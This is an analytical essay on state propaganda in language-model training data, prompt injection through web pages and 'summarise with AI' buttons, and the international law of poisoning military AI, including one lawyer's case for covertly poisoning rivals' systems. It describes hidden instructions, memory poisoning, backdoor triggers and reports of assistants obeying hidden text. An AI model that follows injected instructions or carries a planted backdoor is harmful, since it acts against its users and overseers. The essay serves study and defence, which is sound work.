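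In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on documents that stated the same false facts but cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all. How credible the documents looked had little effect on whether the models learned the facts. People who run influence operations often go to great trouble to look respectable, with copied logos and fake experts. If the finding also holds for pretraining, those efforts would do little to make a model learn false claims, although a respectable-looking page may still be more likely to pass the filters that select training data.

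### State media that nobody aimed at AI

The strongest evidence that propaganda has already affected commercial models involves no known attack on them. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, combines six studies, most of them about China. The Chinese government scripts some news articles and requires outlets to carry them, and it curates others. The researchers call both kinds state-coordinated media.

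The researchers began with CulturaX, a public dataset used to train multilingual models. They compared five-word sequences and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched state-coordinated articles. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24 per cent matched. The average for the whole dataset therefore understates how much of a model's training data on Chinese politics comes from the Chinese state.

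Commercial developers don't reveal their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models by giving them the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed the phrases correctly 3 to 10 per cent of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that their training data included the state media phrases, though not necessarily from a government site.

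To test the effect of such text, the team trained an open model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, on additional documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons when questions were in Chinese and about Chinese politics. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for a general audience in Good Authority, gives an example in which the original model answered that China is an autocracy, while the retrained model answered that it is a democratic country.

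The team warns that recently added documents influence a model more than older ones. In ordinary pretraining the state articles would be scattered among everything else, so their effect there may be smaller. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page on the study's companion site, shows that extra training on general Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable. State-scripted news had the strongest effect, but some of the shift evidently came from Chinese text in general, perhaps because ordinary Chinese pages repeat official language or because their writers avoid criticising the government.

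Commercial models follow the same pattern. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time. The team also compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. Models answering in a country's main language favoured its government more where the press was less free. The article spent almost a year and a half in review, so its models were obsolete by the time it appeared, but the team repeated the country comparison with GPT-5.5 and got a similar result.

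The comparison across countries shows a correlation, and other differences between languages could contribute to it. For instance, developers may put less effort into instruction tuning in Turkmen than in Norwegian. The Chinese experiments make the explanation more plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that none of the six studies could prove it alone.

*Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) takes the idea of laundering from the researchers. Readers of the *People's Daily* know whose newspaper it is, but a chatbot that has learned the newspaper's phrases can repeat them without naming the source, so they look like a machine's neutral conclusions. The Latvian study found a milder version in search, where assistants linked to their sources but rarely explained who owned them.

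"Laundering" usually implies intent, but governments may not have intended their propaganda to influence language models. The Chinese government controls its press mainly to influence Chinese readers, and did so long before language models existed. Waight and colleagues write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models through this route. They expect governments to try in future, if they haven't already started, because the incentive will grow as more people rely on language models.

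### Filtering, and what it throws away

Developers can respond by keeping propaganda out of the training data. The Latvian company Tilde has described in unusual detail how it tried to do this for TildeOpen, its open model for 34 European languages. It first removed sites on public and custom blacklists, including the Pravda network, and regarded removing sanctioned sites as a legal obligation. It still found Russian-language anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining data.

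This is what one would expect if state material spreads the way China's does. Princeton SPIA (2026), the public affairs school where a member of the *Nature* team works, quotes the team on how the same phrasing moves "through newspapers, apps, reposts, and ordinary webpages". A blacklist that excludes the publisher's site would still miss copies of its articles that users paste into forums.

The Tilde team therefore filtered by subject as well. Software sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they contained, and the team deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, this removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. If the deleted documents were of average length, they contained roughly 4 billion tokens, more than all the Macedonian text the team had.

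A filter that works by subject removes text regardless of who wrote it. It would delete a Kremlin essay on the war, but also an exiled Russian journalist's report from Bucha or a family's memories of the siege of Leningrad. The developers admit that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, particularly from forums. Because Russian law already suppresses dissenting views on these subjects, those that remain online are rare and valuable, and the filter removes them along with the official version.

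The developers hoped that text in other languages would add a wider range of views. This is reasonable, because what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, Chinese state media also influenced answers in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems. But the subject filter covered only Russian, so propaganda in Bulgarian or Serbian, which share most of their alphabet with Russian, might affect the model's Russian answers in the same way.

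Nobody knows how well the filtering worked. The developers did not formally test the model for political bias, partly because suitable tests don't exist for most of its languages, and they warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda. Training a second copy without the filter would have given the clearest answer, but it would have cost too much. TildeOpen does show that a small developer can filter for propaganda, and how much text is lost by doing so.

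Graf and colleagues suggest narrower measures, such as removing comments before training or comparing older and newer copies of a page to find text that visitors have added. These would also remove ordinary people's writing, but not whole subjects. They would not filter out the Pravda network, which publishes on its own sites. A blacklist of those sites would still miss comments on a cooking blog, so a developer worried about both threats needs both kinds of filter.

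### The methods of propaganda and the integrity of data

The comment attack uses the methods of a propaganda campaign, with one operator running many automated accounts to repeat a message wherever the public can post. Nobody breaks into the developer's systems, and the crawler copies each page accurately. Using bots may violate a website's rules, but posting through an open comment form doesn't require bypassing any security. The attack is therefore much closer to an influence operation than to a hack in how it gains access.

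Cybersecurity specialists would recognise the effect on the developer, whose dataset now contains text that somebody put there to make the model behave in ways the developer never intended. The NSA guidance defines integrity by whether there are grounds for trusting the data, so by that definition the dataset has lost some of its integrity. NIST's narrower wording about unauthorised alteration fits less well, since the owner of an open comment form has invited strangers to add text.

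The gibberish backdoor strengthens the case for the cybersecurity label. It stops users from getting answers on certain subjects, which is also a loss of availability. The researchers call it a denial-of-service attack, a term from network security. If a state planted such a backdoor through comment forms, "influence operation" would be a poor name for it, even if the posting closely resembled propaganda, because the backdoor doesn't persuade anyone of anything. A planted preference for one side in a war also changes the model's weights, but the attacker wants that change only because it affects what users read. This second attack can accurately be called an influence operation that works by damaging the integrity of training data.

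However, this effect alone is not enough to classify an act. Chinese state media appears to have changed the weights of commercial models without anyone targeting them. If every such change were a cyber operation, a Beijing newspaper would be conducting one against American companies whenever it printed an editorial for its own readers. Security engineers already accept that data can lose integrity by accident, as when a faulty disk or a clerk's mistake corrupts a database. They can use the term "loss of integrity" for the damage whether or not anyone meant to cause it.

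A developer can therefore treat propaganda in its training data as a security problem without accusing any government of a cyber operation. Governments considering sanctions or a public accusation need to know more, including who posted the text and whether they meant it for AI models. Much of the evidence on whether the text affected any models is in training datasets that commercial developers keep secret, so Waight and colleagues had to infer what those models were trained on by prompting them with half-finished slogans.

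## Web pages that give hidden instructions to AI assistants

An AI model may repeat the claims in a false article. It may also treat text in a document or web page as an instruction and do something its user never asked for, which is called prompt injection.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless demonstration with an algebra quiz. The printed page showed five questions, but one version of the file also contained a sixth that only software could read. The testers asked Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for worked answers. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but still solved the hidden problem.

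In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that the weakness exists because language models can't reliably tell instructions from other text. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a retrieved page all reach the model as one stream, and the model predicts what comes next. If a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide an instruction in a CV to approve it. The model may follow that instruction as if the recruiter had written it, even though the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system.

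### Buttons that make a second request

The best-documented commercial case is what Microsoft (2026) named "AI recommendation poisoning" in February. Many websites now have a button that offers to summarise the page with AI. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the request also included an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source. Some assistants store such preferences and use them in later conversations, so clicking the button on a blog post could affect a recommendation weeks later.

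Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic. They found at least 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products.

These figures count different wordings, not clicks or altered memories. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its assistant, Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. The count is therefore good evidence that companies are trying the technique, but little evidence of how well it works. The count may also be too low, because a search of email misses buttons whose links nobody emailed.

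Unlike the quiz and the CV, the buttons, when clicked, put the whole request into the box where the user normally types, so the assistant receives it as the user's own. Even an assistant that could perfectly separate instructions from data would follow it. Showing users the full request, or asking them before saving anything to memory, would protect them better.

The saved entry is also a clearer case of altered data than anything the Pravda network has done. The assistant's record of its user's preferences now contains one the user did not knowingly express, which comes close to NIST's wording about unauthorised alteration. Repairing this is much easier than repairing a poisoned model, because users can delete the entry in their settings once they suspect something is wrong.

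Microsoft traced many of the buttons to ready-made tools, including one called CiteMET. In *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, de Wet (2026) reports that the prompt engineer behind CiteMET said "remember" was never intended to be coercive. That may well be sincere, since marketers often ask customers to remember them. The buttons are still deceptive, because their labels offer only a summary. A button openly labelled "save us as a trusted source" would raise little concern.

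### A vulnerability in the security catalogues

Security bodies classify prompt injection as a software weakness. The NCSC post compares it with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old flaw. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. On a badly built website, an attacker can type an SQL command into an ordinary form and the database will run it. Developers can prevent this by sending the website's own command separately from the visitor's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

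Language models have no such separation, so David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted helper that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers. Developers can mark outside text as data and train models to give it less weight, but these measures only make attacks less likely to succeed. His main advice is to limit what the system can do, so that a model reading a stranger's email, for instance, has no more power than the stranger would. Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff, similarly writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

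MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also takes its framework from cybersecurity. Most of its tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of hackers' methods, and ATLAS defines "impact" as disrupting availability or compromising integrity. Microsoft used the catalogues to classify the buttons as a malicious link, prompt injection and memory poisoning. According to *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, the ATLAS entry that covers memory, an attacker may want to change an agent's answers or its actions.

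Another entry, MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, puts false information and hidden instructions under one technique. This makes sense for a defender, who has to keep both away from an agent, but it is less helpful for deciding what kind of act someone has committed. The entry also describes content placed "on a victim's system", which doesn't obviously include an article on a propagandist's own website.

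*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies indirect prompt injection as an outsider's attack on integrity. The attacker only needs somewhere to put text that the agent will read, and doesn't need to know how the system works internally or have access to the user's conversation.

All this is good reason to make security teams responsible for preventing prompt injection. But it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular injection is a cyber operation, because the catalogues describe methods and mostly ignore who uses them and why. Microsoft could classify a recipe site's marketing under ATLAS as easily as a foreign intelligence service's work.

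### Informing a model and instructing it

When an AI assistant summarises a false article, the lie still has to convince the person who reads the summary, who may doubt it, check it or ignore it. An AI agent, which can send messages, run programs or spend money for its user, may complete a harmful act before anyone reads anything, so the attack can succeed without persuading anyone. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

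A page can inform or instruct a model, and either can lead to a belief or an action, so there are four combinations. The bottom-left example is the misdirected taxi from Harle.

| | The page informs the model | The page or link instructs the model |
|---|---|---|
| **A person has to believe the result** | An assistant summarises a false article | A button tells an assistant to trust a company, and the user later takes its advice |
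| **A machine acts on it** | An assistant sends a taxi to the wrong town because of a false notice | Hidden text tells an agent to make a payment |

The influence label fits the top row. The companies in the Microsoft example instruct a machine, but they do it to win customers, who still have to choose them. The label fits the bottom row badly because no person's opinion is involved. This is true even in the taxi example, where the page that misled the assistant contained no instruction. Whether the influence label fits therefore depends more on the end target than on the form of the text.

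The way this attack works affects whether it counts as a cyber operation. An attacker who hides a payment instruction in a web page never logs in to the victim's account. The agent has permission to use the account and uses it on the attacker's behalf, like the confused deputy the NCSC describes. David C's rule of thumb is that the possible harm equals the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the agent can read private files, that includes a breach of confidentiality. Google searched the public web for prompt injections and found several sites with commands meant to delete all the files on a user's machine. Deleting them would destroy the data's integrity and availability, so a state that did this on purpose, even just by publishing a web page, would be conducting a cyber operation in the narrow sense.

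Hidden instructions and false articles need different defenses. An agent that must ask before it pays anyone is much safer against hidden payment instructions. That precaution doesn't protect against a false article, because an assistant that can only write summaries can still repeat a lie. If developers treated propaganda purely as prompt injection, they would restrict their agents without changing their chatbots' answers.

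Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The visible message is ordinary deception, and the hidden part is a prompt injection. The sender has one purpose in using both, and "fraud" describes it better than "cyber conflict" or "influence operation".

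### What people use hidden instructions for

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 release of Common Crawl. They confirmed prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. After adding data from two sources that scan the internet for connected servers, they counted 15,387 separate instructions in total. Nearly 80 per cent came from site operators, and only 1.4 per cent came from visitors' comments and posts.

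The largest group, with 8,894 instructions, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce rubbish such as random numbers. In other groups, 4,093 instructions were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors. A product, a source or a person was promoted in 1,521, including 48 that recommended a job candidate. Only 157 contained destructive commands, and 13 were meant to steal data. An instruction can belong to more than one group. Nearly all the instructions were meant to replace the model's task outright, which Khodayari and colleagues contrast with "subtle persuasion".

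The hidden instructions rarely worked. The researchers took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, presenting each page in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was 8 per cent for small models that received the page as plain text, and 0.6 per cent for commercial models whose weights are not public. Some attempts failed only because the page was too long for the model to process.

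The survey of threats to agents cites earlier benchmarks with much higher success rates, in which injections worked more than 60 per cent of the time. Researchers designed those attacks to succeed against agents with several tools, whereas Khodayari and colleagues tested whatever injections they found on the web, on models that could only write a summary. The content of the instruction may also matter, though the evidence for this is a single quiz tested on two assistants. The hidden text in Howard's quiz was an instruction to do more of the work the user had already requested, which probably gave the assistants less reason to refuse than an order to drop the task would have.

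Google's search, published in April 2026, found a similar mixture of pranks, search promotion and attempts to keep AI away, with little sophisticated theft. The number of malicious examples rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google did not give the starting number. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August criminals were developing tools to target AI agents this way.

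### Whether states do this

A defender of the influence label could reply that the agent tricked into a payment is a minor case, because state propaganda nearly always works by supplying information. The evidence supports this. The Pravda network and the Foundation to Battle Injustice both publish articles for people or models to repeat. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* describes leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow organisation under American, British and EU sanctions. The files, which Bloomberg obtained, set out a "Project 2026" that uses fake Wikipedia-style reference sites to reach search engines and chatbots. According to the newsletter International Intrigue, they describe the creation of 200,000 German web pages. The files are much stronger evidence of intent to reach AI than anyone has for Pravda, and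 the method they describe is still false information in bulk.

None of the six purposes that Khodayari and colleagues identified is political propaganda. But their search would have missed a good deal because it relied on known phrases, could overlook instructions in languages other than English, and could not detect pages that show the instruction only to particular AI agents. A careful intelligence service might well exploit all three gaps. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran*, an article on how hostile actors manipulate chatbots, lists prompt injection as a technique alongside LLM grooming.

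The reply is therefore probably right about propaganda, which is a good reason to keep the influence label for most of what Russia is known to publish. But it is right partly by definition, because propaganda is an attempt to persuade, so anyone who counts examples of it will mostly find text written to inform. If a state used a hidden instruction to make a ministry's AI agent forward its files, people would call that espionage, and it would never appear in a count of propaganda. We therefore can't use how common propaganda is to decide how to classify that kind of attack.

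Hidden instructions make it harder for a state to deny that AI systems were the target. Investigators still disagree about whether the Pravda network writes for machines, but a sentence that addresses an AI system and is invisible to people leaves little doubt about its intended reader. It doesn't prove who wrote it, especially on a site that accepts comments.

Hidden instructions are not necessarily hostile. Walsh (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that website owners were hiding white text on white backgrounds 25 years ago to rank higher in search results, and the trick has now turned up in an American court filing. In thousands of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, site owners were trying to protect their own material. The companies in Microsoft's report wanted customers, and Microsoft compares their method to adware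 and to the manipulation of search results.

A state broadcaster could put the same button on its articles and tell assistants to remember the broadcaster as the most reliable source of news. The link and the saved memory would work the same way, but this would meet the EU's definition of information manipulation if it were part of a coordinated effort by a foreign government. When a company selling event-planning software does it, it is deceptive marketing, and it makes more sense to report it to a consumer protection agency than to a ministry of defence.

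## Poisoning military AI and the law that would apply

Ministries of defence have more reason to worry about the data their own weapons rely on. Armed forces use AI to recognise vehicles in drone footage, suggest targets and decide which supplies to move first. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, describes the risks in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published on Articles of War, a blog of West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war. Corrupted data could make surveillance software misread terrain, target recognition mistake friendly troops for the enemy, and a logistics tool rank critical supplies too low.

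Poisoning military AI is the strongest case for the cyber label. An attacker usually needs unauthorized access to change a military dataset. The change affects a system and is meant to make a machine malfunction, and only the army or its contractors can repair the damage. If an attacker relabels pictures on a military server, the pictures have lost their integrity under any of the official definitions.

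However, poisoning a model may involve little use of networks. Conti thinks the surest way to poison a rival's model is through a person, such as an engineer who works on it or an agent inside a contractor. If that person changes the files at their own desk, "sabotage" is a more natural term than "cyber operation", although the damage to the data is the same.

None of the writers on this subject points to a confirmed case of one state poisoning another's military AI. Mark Ginsberg, in Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* (2026), says it is unclear whether this problem has already affected the US Defense Department's own systems. He worries that analysts may ask an AI assistant to summarise events in the South China Sea when propaganda on the public web may have shaped the model behind it. But an officer who reads a slanted summary is in much the same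 position as a Latvian voter who reads one, so having military readers doesn't make the propaganda a cyber operation. In Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*, Jennifer Swanson, who held that post, called every commercial language model that learns from the internet "poisoned", but said her main concern was algorithms that inform battlefield decisions.

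### Poisoning a rival before a war

Conti wants the United States to poison its rivals' military AI as a covert action under Title 50 of the United States Code, which covers war and national defence. A covert action is activity to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president has to approve it in a formal finding, and the government has to notify Congress. Conti argues that the poisoning can happen in peacetime, with an intelligence agency in charge and the Defense Department giving technical help.

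He argues that poisoning takes far fewer resources than detecting it. Even the suspicion of poisoning would help the attacker, because commanders who distrust their targeting software may fall back on slower human judgement. He would apply the principles of the law of war as a matter of policy, targeting only military systems and designing triggers that work only in defined military situations. He also accepts that rivals can do the same, and that American forces are especially exposed because they rely on open, commercial and foreign data. A rival might also keep using a poisoned system and blame the United States if it harmed civilians.

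Title 50 governs who in Washington may approve an operation, but not whether the operation violates another country's rights. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, discuss that question in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, which summarises their 2024 chapter on sabotaging the data China uses to develop AI. They think data poisoning is unlikely to amount to a use of force. Whether it breaks the rule against intervention depends on the outcome the attacker intends, not on the corruption of the data alone. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in every case, and they compare it with espionage. They say they are not recommending such operations.

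Their historical examples are less reassuring. Germany destroyed two million tons of war material in New York harbour in 1916, and in the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software that led to a pipeline disaster. These cases show that states commit sabotage in peacetime, but physical destruction on that scale might well count as force today. The legal reasoning that would permit American agencies to corrupt Chinese training data would also permit Chinese agencies to do the same to American data.

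Samuel White, of the National University of Singapore, argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that lawyers have concentrated on the wrong period. He thinks the law of armed conflict can deal with poisoned data once a war exists, but most poisoning would happen earlier, and the harm it causes in a later war does not bring the earlier act under that law. White contrasts data poisoning with poisoning the petrol for an armoured vehicle, which does its damage quickly and affects few civilians. Civilian and military users share datasets, so a corrupted one may cause harm years later in a hospital or an aid agency, and it may be impossible to clean.

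White suggests giving a larger role to the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that appeals to basic humanitarian principles in "cases not covered" by existing rules. Applying it would direct attention to whether harm to civilians was foreseeable, how essential the affected system was and whether anyone could reverse the damage. On the orthodox view, the clause applies only in armed conflict. White also admits that it would not supply precise rules or help prove who was responsible, so it is better as an argument for restraint than as something a victim could enforce.

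The gap he describes is in the law of war, and other rules apply in peacetime. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, lists sovereignty, non-intervention and due diligence among the principles that govern states' use of military AI. But Luo (2026), in *From Compute to Coercion*, observes that victims can often invoke international law only when an act crosses a threshold and they can attribute it to a state. Many smaller acts may add up to serious harm.

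### The comparison with Ukraine's power grid

In *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Captain Scott Pleasants, a US Army reservist, compares attacks on AI with those of Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit. In October 2022 Sandworm cut power in Ukraine during a mass missile strike. It had spent months studying the control systems of electricity substations, then used the grid's own management software to trip the circuit breakers. Pleasants expects attackers to target AI with the same patience. A poisoned model could pass every test and earn its users' trust, then, under conditions the attacker had chosen, let through defective parts or misjudge a threat.

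This comparison works for an attacker who has access to the system. Pleasants' example of poisoning begins with someone who gains access to the training process, perhaps through a company that labels data or a repository of ready-made models. Like Sandworm, this attacker gets into a system and uses its normal operation to do damage. The Pravda network is different because it has no such access and can't control whether a model learns anything from its articles.

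Sandworm could also time the blackout to coincide with the missile strikes, whereas ordinary poisoning takes effect whenever the victim uses the model. An attacker would need a backdoor and a way to show the system its trigger to have similar control. Pleasants also writes that Sandworm did not tamper with the grid in real time, which is hard to reconcile with his account of the circuit breakers.

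The 2022 blackout is a poor guide to how the law treats a covert change to a dataset in peacetime. It happened during a war and had immediate physical effects, so the law of armed conflict already applied to it. He describes attacks on AI, by contrast, as staying below the threshold of war.

### Five legal tests

The most serious legal question is whether an act is a use of force, which Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 17*, one of the CCDCOE's worked examples, limits "force" to armed force and operations comparable to it in scale and effects. Many lawyers think Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, was a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so. Poisoning a model so that it misreads pictures would fall well short of a use of force, at least until the model's mistakes killed someone or destroyed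 something.

The International Court of Justice set out two elements of a prohibited intervention in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. The act must concern a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and it must be coercive. Lawyers call these matters the *domaine réservé*. This domain clearly includes elections, and several governments also include defence, so most of the argument is about coercion.

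Cyber Law Toolkit's *Prohibition of intervention* collects the positions of more than 25 governments, which differ a good deal. Norway defines coercion as compelling a state to do something it would not do voluntarily, and says activities that are "merely influential or persuasive" don't qualify. Canada distinguishes coercion from propaganda, the Czech Republic excludes propaganda unless it breaks some other rule, and Denmark requires an effort designed to have a "decisive impact". The United States calls the prohibition relatively narrow.

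Other governments go further. Costa Rica includes disinformation that misleads voters about candidates, results or the vote itself. Poland includes large targeted campaigns, particularly if they cause civil unrest. Austria gives the example of a disinformation campaign about corruption that eventually makes a government resign. Since 2022 Britain has held that depriving a state of its "freedom of control" over a reserved matter can be enough, even if nobody can name a decision the state had to make or abandon.

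The third test is sovereignty, a state's authority over its territory and public affairs. Pijpers (2025), in *Disinformation in cyberspace*, divides it into territorial integrity and political independence. He draws on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding study of cyber law by international experts. The experts thought an operation could violate territorial integrity by causing physical damage or a lasting loss of function, but couldn't agree on whether altering or deleting stored data would also violate it. An operation can violate political independence without damaging anything, by interfering with a government function such as holding elections or defending the country.

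States disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace. Britain regards it as a general principle, not a separate rule that a cyber operation could violate. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 01*, the US Defense Department doubts that customary international law generally forbids cyber operations on another state's territory without that state's consent. France thinks any unauthorised entry into its systems by another state may violate its sovereignty, while Germany and Canada think the effects must be more than negligible.

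Due diligence applies to the state whose territory an attacker uses. The African Union holds that every state must try to prevent others from using its territory for a prohibited intervention. A third country could therefore be responsible for ignoring an operation on its servers even if it did not help plan it. Van Benthem's *Information Operations under International Law* includes due diligence among the existing rules that require states to act against harmful information operations from their territory.

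The last test applies only in armed conflict, where an "attack" means an act of violence against an opponent. In *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict for AI-Enabled Cyber Operations* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Emily Bobenrieth explains how this definition applies to computers. The *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed that a cyber operation is an attack if someone could reasonably expect it to injure people or damage objects. Most of them also included operations that cause a loss of function requiring new physical parts to repair. Retraining a poisoned model requires no new parts, so the loss of the model alone would probably not meet this test. The American test is whether the operation's effects would count as a use of force if physical means had caused them.

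### Three invented operations

Suppose a country called Orlia carries out three operations against its neighbour Tarnland.

1. Its agents break into a Tarnish army server and change the labels on pictures that will train drones. The drones later mistake Orlian tanks for civilian lorries.
2. It adds doctored satellite pictures to a free public collection. Tarnland's army uses the collection to plan supply routes, and its health service uses it to send out ambulances.
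3. It secretly runs hundreds of websites that publish false stories about a candidate before a Tarnish election, so that AI search tools will repeat them.

| Test | 1. Break-in | 2. Public pictures | 3. Election stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force? | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Prohibited intervention? | Arguable | Doubtful | Usually not |
| Breach of sovereignty? | Probably, if sovereignty is a rule | Disputed | Disputed |
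| An attack, if war has begun? | Depends on what the drones do | Depends on the harm Orlia could foresee | No |

The break-in would probably violate sovereignty for any state that treats sovereignty as a rule. France could object to the entry itself, and others could say that Orlia had interfered with Tarnland's defence. Coercion is harder to show, because Orlia wants the drones to fail and Tarnland can't give in to pressure it doesn't know about. The act would therefore not count as coercion under Norway's test, but it might under Britain's, because Tarnland has lost control of part of its defence. If Orlia threatened to disable more drones unless Tarnland left an alliance, the coercion would be much clearer.

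If the two countries were at war, the break-in might also be an attack. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) argues that this depends mainly on the harm that the person tampering with the system intends or can foresee. Making drones ignore tanks reduces their violence, so it would be hard to call that tampering an attack. If Orlia instead made them fire on Tarnland's own soldiers, it would be responsible for an attack even though Tarnland had launched the drones. A backdoor is more likely to qualify as an attack than ordinary poisoning, because the attacker can control when and how the error occurs.

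The *Oslo Manual*, another expert study of the law of war, transfers an attacker's duties to a hacker who intends a weapon to strike indiscriminately, but not to one who only foresees that it will. Kwik would transfer them to both, because the army using the weapon may be unable to spot the fault in time. But poisoning often happens long before anyone uses the system. If Orlia can't predict where or how Tarnland will use the drones, Kwik thinks it is unreasonable to expect Orlia to weigh the possible civilian casualties.

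The second operation involves no break-in, since anyone may add to the collection and Tarnland chose to use it. It therefore doesn't meet France's test of unauthorised entry, although France also says that producing effects on its territory by digital means may violate its sovereignty. It is doubtful that Orlia coerced Tarnland if it only wanted to send army lorries the wrong way. Britain says that disrupting systems that control emergency medical transport could be an intervention, but only if it is coercive. Germany requires an intention to intervene, while New Zealand says that intention may sometimes be inferred from the effects. Governments could therefore disagree about the case even if they all knew why Orlia did it.

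Conti's promise to choose only military systems is also least useful here, because Orlia can't control who downloads the pictures. In wartime, Orlia would have to take constant care to spare civilians, even if the operation were not an attack, but that duty doesn't apply before a war. White says human rights law may restrain poisoning that foreseeably affects civilian systems, but that its limited reach abroad leaves much of the problem unsolved. His argument that there is a gap in the law is stronger for poisoning than for the break-in.

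Cyber Law Toolkit analyses a campaign much like the third operation, with fake accounts, advertisements from a disguised sponsor and unverifiable stories about candidates. It concludes that spreading this material does not violate sovereignty and is unlikely to be a prohibited intervention. Tampering with an electronic vote count would violate sovereignty and probably also be a prohibited intervention. Propaganda usually fails the coercion test because, unlike a false count, it does not take away voters' choice.

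Pijpers partly disagrees, citing Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that published fake articles on copies of real newspapers' websites. He doubts it was coercive, but thinks it violated the political independence of countries such as France and Germany by misleading people during elections. He adds that it could be a prohibited intervention under Britain's wider definition. That seems doubtful, since Britain's examples of election interference involve disrupting vote counts or preventing voter registration, and its government accepts that states routinely try to influence one another.

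A false notice about polling stations, like the one in Harle, comes closer to coercion than some other false stories because it can stop people from voting without changing their opinions. Germany says that keeping significant groups of citizens from voting could amount to coercion if it seriously disturbed the political system. Misleading half a small town probably wouldn't meet that standard, but aiming the same notice at a whole region might.

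### Whether deceiving a machine changes the answer

It probably makes little difference that Orlia wrote its election stories for AI search tools. The rule against intervention protects a state's freedom to decide, and a chatbot makes no decision on Tarnland's behalf. It only passes the story to voters. The chatbot may hide where the story came from and so make it harder to judge, which slightly strengthens Pijpers' argument about political independence, but voters can still reject the story.

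The answer could change if the deceived machine, unlike the chatbot, exercised public power. If Tarnland's election office used an AI agent to remove dead people from the voter register, Orlia could publish thousands of false death notices online for the agent to find. Voters would lose their right to vote without anyone persuading them or breaking into the office's systems. New Zealand says an operation might violate the rule if it deprives a significant part of the electorate of the ability to vote, which this one could do.

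Lawyers have had a similar argument about perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming legal protection, for instance by pretending to surrender. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that the rule refers to deceiving a human, since a machine only carries out its programming. In 2026 he, White and Dora Velenczei argued for a broader reading in Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*. They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that broadcasts the codes of a medical convoy. The enemy's AI holds its fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill people.

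White, Kwik and Velenczei think this is perfidy even though no person misread a signal. Their test is whether the false signal made the system respect a legal protection that the attacker then exploited. If such tricks were legal, the armies whose AI most reliably respected medical signals would be the most vulnerable, which would encourage them to ignore those signals. This is a good reason to extend the rule on perfidy, but not to treat all deception of machines as unlawful. Armies may lawfully use many other tricks, including false electronic signals, and a chatbot that repeats propaganda hasn't been tricked into respecting a legal protection.

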